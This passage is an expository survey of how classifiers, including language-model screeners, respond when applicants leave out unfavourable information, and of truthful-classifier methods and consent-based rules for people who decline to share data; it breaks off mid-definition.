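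Decision trees sort applicants by a series of questions, such as whether the second score is at least 56, and need a branch for people who gave no answer. Many programs try both branches on the training data and keep the one that fits better. Suppose that 18% of applicants below 56 defaulted, compared with 4% of those at 56 or above and 6% of those without a score. The program will send blanks down the high-score branch, so an applicant with a score of 20 can get there by leaving the field empty. If 15% of applicants without a score had defaulted, the program would send blanks down the low-score branch instead. A single split therefore treats every blank as either a high score or a low one.

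Large models combine hundreds of trees, and the same blank may be treated as a high score at one split and a low score at the next. Whether leaving a question blank helps an applicant can therefore depend on their other answers. If the training data contained no blanks, the software chooses the default branch by convention, for example by sending blanks to the branch with the most training cases. In lending, that will often be the branch with the lower-risk applicants.

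Of these rules, only refusing every incomplete form always removes the incentive to withhold information. But it also shuts out people who have nothing to report, which gives them a reason to invent a value.

### What happens after people respond

The other rules base the value they assign to a blank on past applicants, and that value can become wrong once people react to it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. 200 of them truly lack a second score, and 6% of that group would default. Another 150 have low scores, and 20% would default. The remaining 650 have good scores, and 4% would default. The lender accepts any group with a default rate under 10%.

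At first everyone reports the score they have, so the lender accepts applicants who leave the field blank and rejects those with low scores. The low scorers then learn to leave it blank too. Now 350 people leave it blank, of whom 12 + 30 = 42 default, a rate of 12%. When the lender retrains its model on these results, the model rejects all 350.

| | Blank forms | Default rate among blanks | Loans made | Default rate on loans |
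|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports | 200 | 6% | 850 | 4.5% |
| Low scorers hide | 350 | 12% | 1,000 | 6.8% |
| After retraining | 350 | 12% | 650 | 4.0% |

The last row has the lowest default rate, but the lender now refuses 200 people who hid nothing, 188 of whom would have repaid. A manager who watches only the default rate will miss this and think that retraining solved the problem. Before retraining, hiding harmed the lender by causing 30 extra defaults. Now it mostly harms the people without a score, and the lender loses their business.

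More retraining cannot separate two groups that hand in identical forms, so the lender has to accept both, at 12%, or neither.

Low scorers no longer gain by hiding, so some may go back to reporting. Once fewer than 80 of the 150 hide, the default rate among applicants with blanks falls below 10%. A lender that can see how these applicants repay other lenders might then accept blanks again, and low scorers would gain by hiding again. But if the lender sees only its own loans, it would never learn that the rate had fallen, because it has stopped lending to anyone with a blank.

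The same threshold of 80 means the collapse may not happen. If only half of the low scorers realize they should hide their scores, applicants with blank scores default at 9.8%, and the retrained model keeps accepting them. The lender then carries 15 extra defaults indefinitely, and the people without a score keep their loans. Retraining is also slow. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JevRisk*, a paper on scoring bank customers with a language model, that each label for a credit model can take months of repayment history. Early hiders keep their advantage for at least that long.

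Under mean imputation, retraining moves the harm to different people. Suppose the 650 good scores average 66 and the 150 low scores average 34, for an overall average of 60. When the low scorers withhold their scores, the average visible score rises to 66, so the retrained system fills blanks with 66 instead of 60. Without an indicator for missing scores, the model cannot distinguish a reported 66 from a blank filled in as 66. Defaults by people who left their scores blank therefore raise the estimated risk of people who really did score 66.

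### Why tests on past data miss the problem

Developers usually test a model on past applicants whom they kept out of the training data. In the example, 6% of past applicants with blanks defaulted, and the model estimates 6%, so the test shows no error. After launch, the model still estimates 6% for applicants with blanks, but 12% of them default. A larger test set of past applicants would not reveal the error, because none of them were responding to the new model.

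Such a test can even favor the rule that is easiest to exploit. In the scorecard, 6% of past applicants with blanks defaulted. The indicator predicts this rate correctly, while mean imputation predicts 8.3%. A developer choosing the more accurate model will therefore use the indicator, which rewards a blank like a score of 67 instead of 60.

Tests of robustness to missing data have a similar limit. *Data Language Models* reports a test in which researchers deleted values at random from 15 datasets and measured how well each system ranked cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost, a widely used program based on decision trees, scored 0.92 with complete data and 0.64 when 70% of values were missing and replaced with averages. The paper's own model, which uses the pattern of gaps as information, still scored 0.88. Random deletion removes favorable and unfavorable values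 alike, so the average remains a fair guess for what is missing. Applicants delete only the unfavorable ones, so a model can do very well on this test and still reward omission.

### Omission in text that language models score

A language model that scores a CV or a personal statement has no fill-in value or default branch that anyone can look up. Even when the input is a table, developers may leave the empty fields out of the prompt. *JoLT* (2025) reports that this worked at least as well as imputation. The only way to learn how such a model treats an omission is to score the same application with and without the item.

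Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether omitting information leads to a better result from an AI system. The closest to a direct test is *Penalizing Transparency?* by Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in which two language models rated a news article with and without a line saying that AI tools had helped to write it. On a seven-point scale, the line lowered ratings by 0.112 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.133 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so leaving it out gave a slight advantage. The experiment used only one article.

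Job applications often ask about disability. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) showed five small language models three candidates who differed only in their answer to this question: yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". All five models most often chose the candidate who said no. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to answer to the one who said yes, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Compared with saying yes, declining would therefore help a disabled applicant with some models and hurt with others, and the applicant has no way to know which model an employer uses. An open refusal also differs from a blank answer, and employers rarely compare otherwise identical candidates.

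In a larger experiment, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed only the statement about how the researchers had used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions. A statement that AI had helped with the writing made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings, but a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered the ratings of three. In a simulated conference, the share of accepted papers that were rejected on a second review was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with those penalties than without them. Both statements were compared with one that the researchers had used no AI, because the conference requires a statement of some kind. That statement would be false for researchers who had used an agent, so the result measures the reward for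 misreporting, and the reward for silence may be different.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made pairs of CVs in which one listed one to three more relevant qualifications than the other, and asked nine models to choose the better candidate or declare a tie. When the CVs differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the fuller one in about 90% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in about 55%. Most of the errors were ties, so leaving out a qualification often did not hurt the candidate but seldom helped. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the thinner CV in about 14% of pairs for software jobs. These models are now old, and the missing items were all strengths, whereas someone who withholds information strategically leaves out weaknesses.

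Language models may also penalize people who have nothing to report. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) varied the profiles of invented freelancers and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave some of its heaviest penalties to those with no earlier work on the platform. The study did not test whether someone with a bad record would do better by starting a new account.

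### Whether the model notices the gap

An omission can count against someone only if the model notices it, and language models have trouble noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. Models that almost perfectly identified lines inserted into poems missed many of the lines deleted from them. Marking each gap improved their scores by 35.7% on average.

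*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a more realistic test, in which language models checked medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The study measured how often a model scored a flawed note below an intact version of the same note, where guessing would give 0.50. The models reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

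A model that reads a personal statement has no transcript to compare it with. If the applicant leaves out a failed course, nothing in the text points to the gap, so the model probably won't penalize the omission. An empty field on a form, by contrast, is visible to the model, at least if the developer includes it in the prompt.

Marking data as missing does not determine what a model will infer from the gap. Kobayashi and colleagues asked language models to estimate the risk of death for 500 heart patients, either leaving out tests that had not been run or listing them as "Not measured". Listing them raised some estimates and lowered others, but barely affected average accuracy. Asking the models to work out what the gaps might mean gave mixed results. Telling them what the gaps meant, for example that doctors skip a test when a patient is stable, improved accuracy at every model size.

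An operator can write a rule for blank fields into the prompt, but the rule has the same weakness as a missing-value indicator. If the prompt tells the model to treat blanks as harmless, people with something to hide will leave fields blank.

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes a system with an explicit rule for missing information. Purdue University used GPT-5.2 to score about 1,200 personal statements for a summer research program, and a coordinator then reviewed the scores and made the selection. The instructions award up to 18 points, 6 of them for how applicants dealt with challenges. On problem solving, an applicant who mentions no challenge gets 0, the same as one who shows an inability to cope. Applicants who coped badly therefore gain nothing on this item by leaving the challenge out, while those who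 coped well but would prefer to keep it private can lose a third of the available points.

In *BiasLab* (2026), ten language models all gave answers that leaned toward the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others. These answers are weak evidence of how the same models would score a CV with a gap, and a poor substitute for testing it.

A test of omission also needs a control, because removing a sentence changes a text's wording and length as well as its content. Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* that models' decisions about a CV can change when only its presentation does. Alongside the versions with and without the damaging fact, the test should therefore include one that keeps the fact but rewords the text around it. No study described here has run that test on a full application.

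## Classifiers that never reward omission

A lender can remove the incentive to withhold information without refusing every incomplete form, as long as its classifier never gives an applicant a better result for leaving out answers. Krishnaswamy and colleagues worked out what all such truthful classifiers have in common and designed three methods for training one.

### The model

As before, $x$ stands for everything an applicant has, with $x_i$ for feature $i$, and $x|_S$ for the form that keeps only the features in $S$. The label $y$ is 1 for people the decision-maker would want to accept and 0 for the rest, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of $(x,y)$ in the population before anyone hides anything. Write $x\to x'$ if $x'=x|_S$ for some $S$, so that someone who has $x$ can submit $x'$. Everyone wants to be accepted, and submits whichever form achieves that. The error rate of a classifier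 $f$ is therefore

$$\ell_{\mathcal D}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,y\neq\max_{x':\,x\to x'}f(x')\Big].$$

Ordinary training leaves out the maximum and counts how often $y$ differs from $f(x)$. Zhang and Conitzer (2021) proved in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* that picking the classifier with the fewest errors on honest data gives no useful guarantee about its errors once people respond to it.

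In this notation, truthfulness means that $f(x)\ge f(x')$ whenever $x\to x'$. The maximum is then $f(x)$, so the strategic error rate equals the ordinary one.

Restricting the search to truthful classifiers costs nothing. Take any classifier $f$ and define a new one that gives each person the best decision they could have obtained from $f$ by leaving things out:

$$f'(x)=\max_{x':\,x\to x'}f(x').$$

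Everyone ends up with the same decision as before, and the new classifier is also truthful. If $x_1\to x_2$, then someone with $x_1$ can submit every form that someone with $x_2$ can, because omitting features in two steps is the same as omitting them all at once. The maximum for $x_1$ is therefore at least as large as the maximum for $x_2$. Economists call this kind of result a revelation principle, meaning that any outcome a rule achieves when people respond strategically can also be achieved by some rule under which they report honestly.

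The lender in the opening example fills blanks with 60. The truthful version of its classifier uses the reported score if it is above 60 and uses 60 otherwise. Nobody gains by leaving the field blank, but the applicant with a score of 40 still gets the loan, so truthfulness alone does not keep bad risks out. The lender benefits only if it searches the truthful classifiers for the one with the fewest errors.

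### The college with two tests

In the paper's example of this search, a college accepts either the SAT or the ACT, each score is high or low, and applicants fall into eight equally common groups.

| SAT | ACT | Share the college should accept |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | 90% |
| high | low | 70% |
| low | high | 30% |
| low | low | 10% |
| high | not taken | 60% |
| not taken | high | 60% |
| low | not taken | 20% |
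| not taken | low | 20% |

If everyone reported honestly, the college would accept the four groups above 50% and make the wrong decision for 25% of applicants. But applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can hide their SAT score and get in as ACT-only applicants, which raises the error rate to 30%.

The college can either accept both of these groups or reject both. Accepting both leaves the error rate at 30%, and rejecting both lowers it to 27.5%, so the best classifier rejects everyone who submits only a high ACT score. It accepts applicants who submit only a high SAT score, although they are equally likely to deserve admission, because anyone who could imitate them by hiding a low ACT score belongs to a group that the college wants anyway.

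Admitting ACT-only applicants by lottery would not help. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, show that some rule without lotteries is among the best truthful rules if the decision-maker's loss is convex in how good the outcome is for the applicant, which is always true when there are only two outcomes.

### Finding the best rule with a minimum cut

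Eight groups are few enough to compare the possible rules by hand. For larger problems, Krishnaswamy and colleagues turn the search into a standard network problem, finding a minimum cut. In a network of pipes that carry water from a source to a drain, a cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops the flow, and the minimum cut is the one with the smallest total capacity. Fast algorithms for finding it have existed for decades.

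Each possible form $x$ becomes a junction. The pipe from the source to $x$ has a capacity equal to the share of the population who have $x$ and should be rejected. The pipe from $x$ to the drain has a capacity equal to the share who have $x$ and should be accepted. Stopping the flow through $x$ requires cutting one of these two pipes. Cutting the source pipe means accepting $x$, and cutting the drain pipe means rejecting it. In either case, the capacity of the cut pipe is the share of the population who have $x$ and are wrongly classified.

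To represent the incentives, the graph has an edge of infinite capacity from $x$ to $x'$ whenever $x\to x'$. If a rule rejected $x$ but accepted $x'$, then $x$ would be on the source side of the cut and $x'$ on the sink side, so the cut would include this edge and have infinite capacity. Every finite cut is therefore a truthful classifier, and the minimum cut gives the one with the fewest errors.

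In the college example, with errors measured in eighths of the applicant pool, rejecting the low-SAT, high-ACT group adds an error of 0.3 and accepting the ACT-only group adds 0.4. Their total of 0.7 is the lowest for any pair of decisions, but an infinite pipe between the two groups rules this pair out. Accepting both groups gives an error of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and rejecting both gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the minimum cut rejects both.

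The method extends to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a choice between several interest rates. Zhang and colleagues build a larger network in which pipes of infinite capacity ensure that if one type of applicant gets an outcome, anyone who can pass for that type gets one at least as good. They also consider costs that depend on all the decisions together, such as when a college has a limited number of places.

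The minimum cut is optimal when the decision-maker knows the whole population, but a lender has only a sample. If two features can take any value between 0 and 1, a new applicant will almost certainly match nobody in the records, and the method rejects everyone it cannot match. Sorting values into a few bins, such as "below 56" and "56 or above", makes matches more common.

### Taking the best of several classifiers

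Krishnaswamy and colleagues' second method rests on a theorem about the form of every truthful classifier. Consider classifiers that each use a fixed set of features, ignore all the others, and reject anyone who lacks one of the features in the set. Combine several of them by accepting a person if at least one accepts:

$$f(x)=\max_j f_j(x).$$

The theorem states that a classifier is truthful if and only if one can write it in this way.

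Taking the best answer from a set of classifiers, each of which needs certain features, never rewards omission. Someone who drops a feature loses access to the classifiers that need it and gets the same answer as before from the rest. Conversely, any truthful $f$ can be built this way, using one classifier for each set of features. Each classifier applies $f$ to its own features alone and rejects anyone who does not have them all. Because $f$ is truthful, none of these classifiers accepts a person whom $f$ rejects when they report all their features. The classifier for all the features the person has gives the same answer as $f$.

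Suppose the lender approves anyone who has at least 70 base points, and also anyone whose base points and optional second score add up to at least 100. An applicant with 75 base points and a second score of 10 is approved on the base points alone, so reporting the 10 does no harm. An applicant with 45 base points and a second score of 60 is approved because the two add up to 105. An applicant with 45 and 40 is rejected whether or not they report the second score. Under any truthful rule, reporting an optional feature either helps a person or makes no difference.

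To train such a rule, the decision-maker first chooses the sets of features and starts with any classifier for each set. It then picks one classifier, collects the training cases that all the others reject, and retrains it to make as few errors as possible on those cases. The remaining cases don't matter because another classifier will accept them anyway. The decision-maker retrains each classifier in turn this way, and repeats the round until the number of errors stops falling. No step can increase the number of errors, and the procedure continues only if a round removes at least one, so it always ends. On the balanced Australian data, with logistic regressions as the classifiers, Krishnaswamy and colleagues needed 4.28 rounds on average.

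The procedure is a form of hill climbing that makes one improvement at a time, so it can stop at a rule that is good but not the best. The proof that it ends assumes that each retraining step finds the best classifier of its kind, which standard software only approximates.

The number of feature sets matters a great deal. If the ensemble has $n$ classifiers and the lender trains it on $m$ applicants, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the training data by at most

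$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{dn\,\log (dn)\,\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. For linear classifiers on $k$ features, it is $k+1$. If the ensemble used every set of 20 features, the bound would be useless, so the lender has to pick a small number of sets. Krishnaswamy and colleagues suggest using all combinations of a few valuable features, or only single features and pairs.

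Zhang and Conitzer found another bound for truthful classifiers that does not depend on the family of classifiers, and they suggest that truthfulness helps prevent overfitting. This protection is limited, since the minimum cut is truthful and still fails on continuous data. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) covers any pattern of possible changes to a person's data, including omission. When a perfect classifier exists, the number of training cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of forms that one person's data can take. For a million forms, the natural logarithm is only about 14.

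### Logistic regression with non-negative weights

Neither the minimum cut nor the ensemble copes well with dozens of features. The third method is a small change to logistic regression, which many lenders already use. The model accepts a person if

$$\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)\ge 0.5,\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A classifier that sums weighted features never rewards omission if every feature is shifted so that its lowest value is 0, blanks are entered as 0, and every weight $\beta_i$ is at least 0. Each feature then adds zero or more to the total, so omitting one can't raise it. After each training update, the software resets any negative weight to 0. The intercept $\beta_0$ must still be allowed to go negative. The paper's pseudocode resets it too, which would make the model accept everyone, because a sum of non-negative terms never falls below the cutoff.

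A feature that counts against people, such as the number of missed payments, needs a negative weight. The method would reset that weight to 0 and so ignore the feature. One remedy is to replace the feature with an inverted copy, which is 12 minus the number of missed payments if 12 is the most anyone can have. A perfect record then adds the most to the total, while missing 12 payments or leaving the field blank adds nothing.

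The other remedy is to sort the values into bins and give each bin its own non-negative weight. Bins can also handle a feature for which both very high and very low values are bad signs, and they reduce the penalty for a blank. The scorecard from the previous section adds 0.05 to the log-odds of repayment for each point of the second score. If the lender entered a blank as a score of 0 without refitting the model, an applicant with debts at 20% of income and no second score would have an estimated default risk of 65%. If the scorecard instead used a single bin for scores of 56 or more, a blank would count the same as any score below 56.

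A lender that requires some features from every applicant can leave the weights on those features unrestricted, since nobody can withhold them. The debt ratio in the scorecard is one such feature.

### Results on the credit data

The earlier experiments on the four credit datasets used four features per applicant. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also ran the experiment with all the features: 15 in the Australian data, 20 in the German, 23 in the Taiwanese and 64 in the Polish. They averaged accuracy over 100 runs and otherwise kept the same setup, in which 20% of the values were deleted and guessing would be right about half the time.

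| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages filled in, honest applicants | 80.2% | 66.3% | 72.9% | 65.7% |
| Averages filled in, strategic applicants | 70.1% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| The same with bins, honest applicants | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| The same with bins, strategic applicants | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Non-negative weights with bins | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
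| Non-negative weights without bins | 79.8% | 65.4% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Ensemble of single features and pairs, with bins | 78.2% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 64.4% |
| Minimum cut with bins | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |

The last four methods are truthful, so they score the same whether or not applicants are strategic. Ordinary logistic regression with averages filled in became little better than guessing on three of the four datasets. On the Australian data, this method had lost only half a percentage point with four features but lost ten points with all 15, because more optional features give applicants more chances to find one where the average is more favorable than their own value.

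Of the methods in the table, non-negative weights with bins did best against strategic applicants in Australia, Poland and Taiwan, and in Germany it was 0.1 points behind the version without bins. Some of the advantage comes from the bins. With honest applicants in Poland, this truthful method beat ordinary regression, 77.3% to 72.9%, but ordinary regression with bins reached 78.3%. When both methods used bins and everyone was honest, truthfulness lowered the score by 0.4 points in Australia, 0.6 in Germany, 1.0 in Poland and 3.0 in Taiwan.

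These figures allow an estimate of how many applicants would have to withhold information before the truthful method became more accurate than the ordinary one. If a random share of applicants leave out whatever serves them best and the rest report everything, the ordinary method's accuracy falls in proportion to that share. The two methods are equally accurate when about 4% of applicants withhold information this way in Poland, 5% in Australia, 6% in Germany and 15% in Taiwan. The experiment by Hagenbach and Salas suggests that real applicants rarely find the best omission, so the true shares are probably higher, but still low enough that a lender with many optional fields should worry.

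Training a separate model for each combination of available features was even more fragile. With four features and no deleted values, the method was right for 86.1% of Australian applicants, whether honest or strategic, because it rejected anyone whose combination of blanks did not appear in the training data. After the researchers deleted 10% of the values, it was right for 82.7% of honest applicants and 54.3% of strategic ones. The deletions gave applicants many alternative models to choose from, each trained on very few cases.

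The truthful methods also scored poorly in some tests. With four features and no bins, the minimum cut scored 50.1% on the Polish data, where all four features were continuous. Bins raised this to 69.2%. Non-negative regression scored 49.9% on the Taiwanese data, as one would expect if all four features counted against applicants and the method ignored them. Inverted copies raised its score to 67.1%, and bins raised it to 64.6%. On the Polish data with all features, however, inverted copies scored only 53.8%, compared with 77.3% for bins. Krishnaswamy and colleagues generally prefer bins, but these results give lenders a reason to try both.

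With four features, the ensemble was the most dependable method without bins, though filling in averages sometimes did as well. On the Polish data, for example, filling in averages scored 66.0% against strategic applicants and the ensemble scored 65.9%.

All these figures come from balanced data, but in practice most loan applicants are good risks. About 93% of the original Polish cases should have been accepted, so a model that accepted everyone would be right about 93% of the time. Strategic applicants pushed ordinary models toward accepting everyone, so their accuracy looked excellent. The harm is visible in a score for how well a model ranks good cases above bad ones, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. On the unbalanced Polish data with four features and bins, strategic withholding lowered ordinary regression's score from 0.78 to 0.63, while non-negative regression scored 0.76.

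### Honest training data and known rules

All three methods assume that the past applicants they learn from reported everything they had. If those applicants were hiding bad scores, the training data are wrong and no later step corrects them. Suppose the college's past applicants had learned to hide low SAT scores behind high ACT scores. Its records would then show no applicants with a low SAT and a high ACT score, and twice as many ACT-only applicants, of whom it should accept 45% instead of 60%. The minimum cut would still reject the ACT-only applicants, which is the right decision in this case. But the college could no longer tell that people who have no SAT score do twice as well as people with a low one, or work out what it would gain by telling them apart.

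Krishnaswamy and colleagues' method needs training data from before anyone responded to a classifier, and they name removing this requirement as the first problem for future work. They suggest training on data from people who were responding to a known earlier classifier, or updating the classifier as applicants arrive. Later work on people who alter their features often has the same requirement. For example, Podimata's survey describes a 2024 method by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that also needs data from before anyone responded. A lender could get such data from a period when the optional field had no effect on decisions, if applicants believed that it had none.

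The model also assumes that people know the classifier. Truthful classifiers depend less on this assumption than others do, because full reporting is the best choice whatever the details of the rule. They also avoid the problem Shao found with hidden classifiers, where people respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. If $f(x)\ge f(x')$ held for every earlier classifier, it holds for any weighted average of them, so people will still report everything. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies partial disclosure, where regulation requires the operator to reveal part of the classifier and the operator chooses which part. It deals with altered features, where the operator may benefit from keeping people uncertain. An operator using a truthful classifier for withheld features has no such reason for secrecy.

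Applicants have to believe that the rule is truthful. The Dartmouth applicants who wrongly withheld good scores would have hurt their chances under a truthful rule too. It is simple to tell people that a blank can never help them, and this is true of any such rule. A large ensemble is harder to publish than a short list of points, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues accept that a rule people can understand may be less accurate. They cite admission to the Indian Institutes of Technology and Canadian immigration as systems that already publish their criteria.

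### When people can also lie

The revelation principle above relies on people being able to omit information but not invent it. Economists study such limits as partial verification, where the decision-maker can rule out some false claims but not all. The subject goes back to Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), which gives the conditions under which the revelation principle holds when the claims a person can make depend on the truth about that person.

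Their best-known example can be restated in terms of lending. Suppose incomes are low, middle or high, and people can overstate theirs by one level. The lender wants to approve middle and high earners. If it approves everyone who reports at least a middle income, low earners will overstate theirs and be approved too. If it approves only people who report a high income, middle earners will overstate theirs and be approved, but low earners can't claim an income that high. The lender then approves the people it wants to, but only because middle earners lie. No rule under which everyone reports honestly can achieve this, because a rule that approves honest middle earners also approves low earners who claim a middle income.

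The example works because two lies in sequence can achieve a misreport that a single lie cannot. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, when everyone wants the same outcomes, the revelation principle holds if and only if $a$ can pass for $c$ whenever $a$ can pass for $b$ and $b$ can pass for $c$. Omission always meets this condition. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard even for yes-or-no decisions, so no known method is fast in every case. The methods in this section would still find the best truthful rule, but a rule that leads some people to lie might be better.

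Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, argues that the principle survives if we separate what people say from the evidence they show. In the income example, a middle earner would truthfully state a middle income, and the rule would then require whatever evidence that person could use to pass as a high earner. The evidence would be as misleading as before. This helps theorists work out what is possible, but gives a lender little reason to prefer such a rule.

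Many forms ask whether the applicant has a second score, so someone who hides one must answer "no". That is misreporting, but it looks the same as a blank to a lender who cannot check the answer, so the model still applies. If applicants could also invent a good score, non-negative weights would reward them for it and the guarantee would fail. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) covers cases in between, where people can misstate the facts with moderate effort or expense. In the older models of evidence, a person either has a document or cannot produce it at all.

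Checks that sometimes fail can still help. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies a decision-maker who can give each person a test that they pass with some probability. Anyone can fail on purpose without the decision-maker knowing. Since people who have a document can withhold it, a test can single out those who have it but never those who lack it.

In the college example, suppose the college could ask the testing company about hidden SAT scores and caught a share $q$ of the people hiding one, with no false alarms. Accepting ACT-only applicants would then give a loss of $0.4+0.7(1-q)+0.3q=1.1-0.4q$ eighths, compared with 0.9 for rejecting them. The college should accept them if the check catches more than half of those who hide a score.

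*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version of the revelation principle for partial verification that covers repeated interactions in which an agent also takes actions that nobody else observes. It does not address how to train a classifier on incomplete forms.

### The cost to people who lack the data

A truthful classifier cannot treat a blank better than the worst value a person could have reported. People who have nothing to report therefore do no better than people with the same base features and very low scores. In the college example, such a classifier rejects all the ACT-only applicants with high scores. They are an eighth of all applicants, and the college should have accepted 60% of them.

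Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data. They call this "to some extent inevitable", because if a classifier accepted people who reported no features, anyone could be accepted by withholding everything. They add that the harm becomes a question of fairness when some groups tend to have more missing data. If many schools in poor districts offered only the ACT, for example, most of the harm would fall on students there.

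The reply is right that people without data cannot do better than people who hide it, but that doesn't settle how well both should do. The college could accept the ACT-only applicants together with those who hide a low SAT score. This rule would also be truthful, but it would raise the error rate from 27.5% to 30%. The choice depends on how much the college minds each kind of error. The college can give more weight to wrongly rejecting someone who took only the ACT by widening that group's pipe to the drain in the minimum-cut calculation. Once this error counts a third more than the others, the best rule accepts the ACT-only applicants.

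The college could also let people prove that they lack a score. If a school certified that its students could take only the ACT, the college could tell applicants from that school apart from those hiding an SAT score and judge them separately. The certificate would have to be hard for others to get, and some of the school's students might still have taken the SAT elsewhere.

The credit experiments provide little evidence of how large the harm is in practice. The researchers deleted values at random, so no group of applicants had more gaps than another, and they reported accuracy only for all applicants together. To measure the harm, a lender would need to compare how often it wrongly refuses applicants with complete and incomplete records, using the gaps its applicants really have.

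The guarantee also covers only the decision. Krishnaswamy and colleagues concede that the features people would otherwise have withheld may be sensitive or private, and that a decision-maker could misuse them. A truthful classifier may refuse someone who kept a diagnosis off a form for that reason, with no wish to deceive anyone. Consent-based rules start instead from that person's interests, and under them declining to share should not count against the person.

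## Protecting people who decline to share data

Suppose a health insurer asks every customer for their age and state of residence, and invites them to install a fitness app that may lower their premium. Some customers decline the app because they don't want an insurer tracking their movements. A truthful classifier, under which nobody gains by withholding information, may treat them as if they never exercised. In *I Prefer Not To Say* (2024), Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that people who keep their data private should not be worse off for it, and work out what a model must do to meet that standard.

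The case for protecting them has four steps:

1. The choice to share or decline is itself evidence about a person.
2. People who decline have not agreed to the use of that evidence.
3. If declining costs them money, they are not free to decline.
4. They should therefore get the decision that their base features alone support.

Declining to share data is itself evidence about a person. People who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more than people who don't, so an insurer can guess at a customer's fitness from their refusal to use an activity-tracking app.

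Whether the insurer needs permission to use this evidence is more contentious. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case in which a borrower gives her name and address and the lender's software infers that she is a woman in a small town. The paper treats this as a privacy harm because she did not start the inference and could not have refused it. It also argues that such an inference about a protected attribute is unlawful, though no regulator has yet tested that view. Insurers routinely estimate risk from age and state of residence without customers' consent to each estimate. The fitness data differ because the insurer told its customers that sharing them was optional. If it then draws inferences from a refusal, it gets part of the information that the customer refused to give.

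Charging people more when they decline to share data is not always coercive. Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020), in *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, distinguish offers, threats and warnings. An insurer that keeps its usual premium and adds a discount for sharing data makes an offer. An insurer that raises its usual premium to push customers into sharing makes a threat. If low-risk customers have already left for competitors that reward sharing, and the insurer has to charge the rest more to stay solvent, it is only giving a warning when it announces the increase.

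A customer who keeps their data private pays the same higher premium whether the insurer warned or threatened them. The difference between a warning and a threat therefore determines whether the insurer wronged the customer, but not whether the customer needs protection. Loi and colleagues admit that even company insiders may disagree about whether a premium increase was unavoidable. They also see dangers in voluntary sharing. Once the data exist, the insurer can raise premiums for people who exercise less, and an employer or a jealous husband can demand to see the records.

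Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, argues that even when people control their own data, unraveling will push them to share it once they can easily prove good news about themselves. Among the legal remedies he compares, a ban on asking rarely works, because job applicants with the preferred answer volunteer it. A ban on telling works for banks, which may not publicize the results of their official examinations, but applying one to ordinary people would be hard to reconcile with their right to free speech. Decision-makers may also rely on another signal. For example, colleges that promise to ignore financial need can admit more early applicants, who tend to need less aid.

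Peppet therefore prefers to ban the use of certain information. In the United States, judges tell juries not to hold silence against a defendant, contrary to Hart and colleagues' recommendation, and a 2008 law bars health insurers from using genetic information. Peppet concedes that such bans are paternalistic, since they block the use of information that both sides want used. Leemann and colleagues propose a milder rule that lets the insurer use whatever customers choose to share and bans it only from using their silence.

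The last step is that people who decline to share data should get the decision their base features support. This needs a precise definition, and it leaves somebody worse off.

### The rule against inference from unavailability

Leemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a table of insurance records. Three customers live in New South Wales and have a basic plan. Two shared their optional fitness scores and cost 3,000 and 5,000 dollars to treat. The third did not share a score and cost 64,000. A model that fits these records exactly will predict 64,000 for the next such customer who doesn't share a score. A model that uses only the base features, state and plan, would predict 24,000, the average of all three.

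The paper's rule, called availability inference restriction, has two parts. For non-disclosers, the model may use only a function $g$ of the base features. And $g$ may not predict their outcomes better than $f^\ast$, the best model that uses only the base features and learns from everyone:

$$\mathbb E[L(g(B),Y)\mid A=0]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[L(f^\ast(B),Y)\mid A=0].$$

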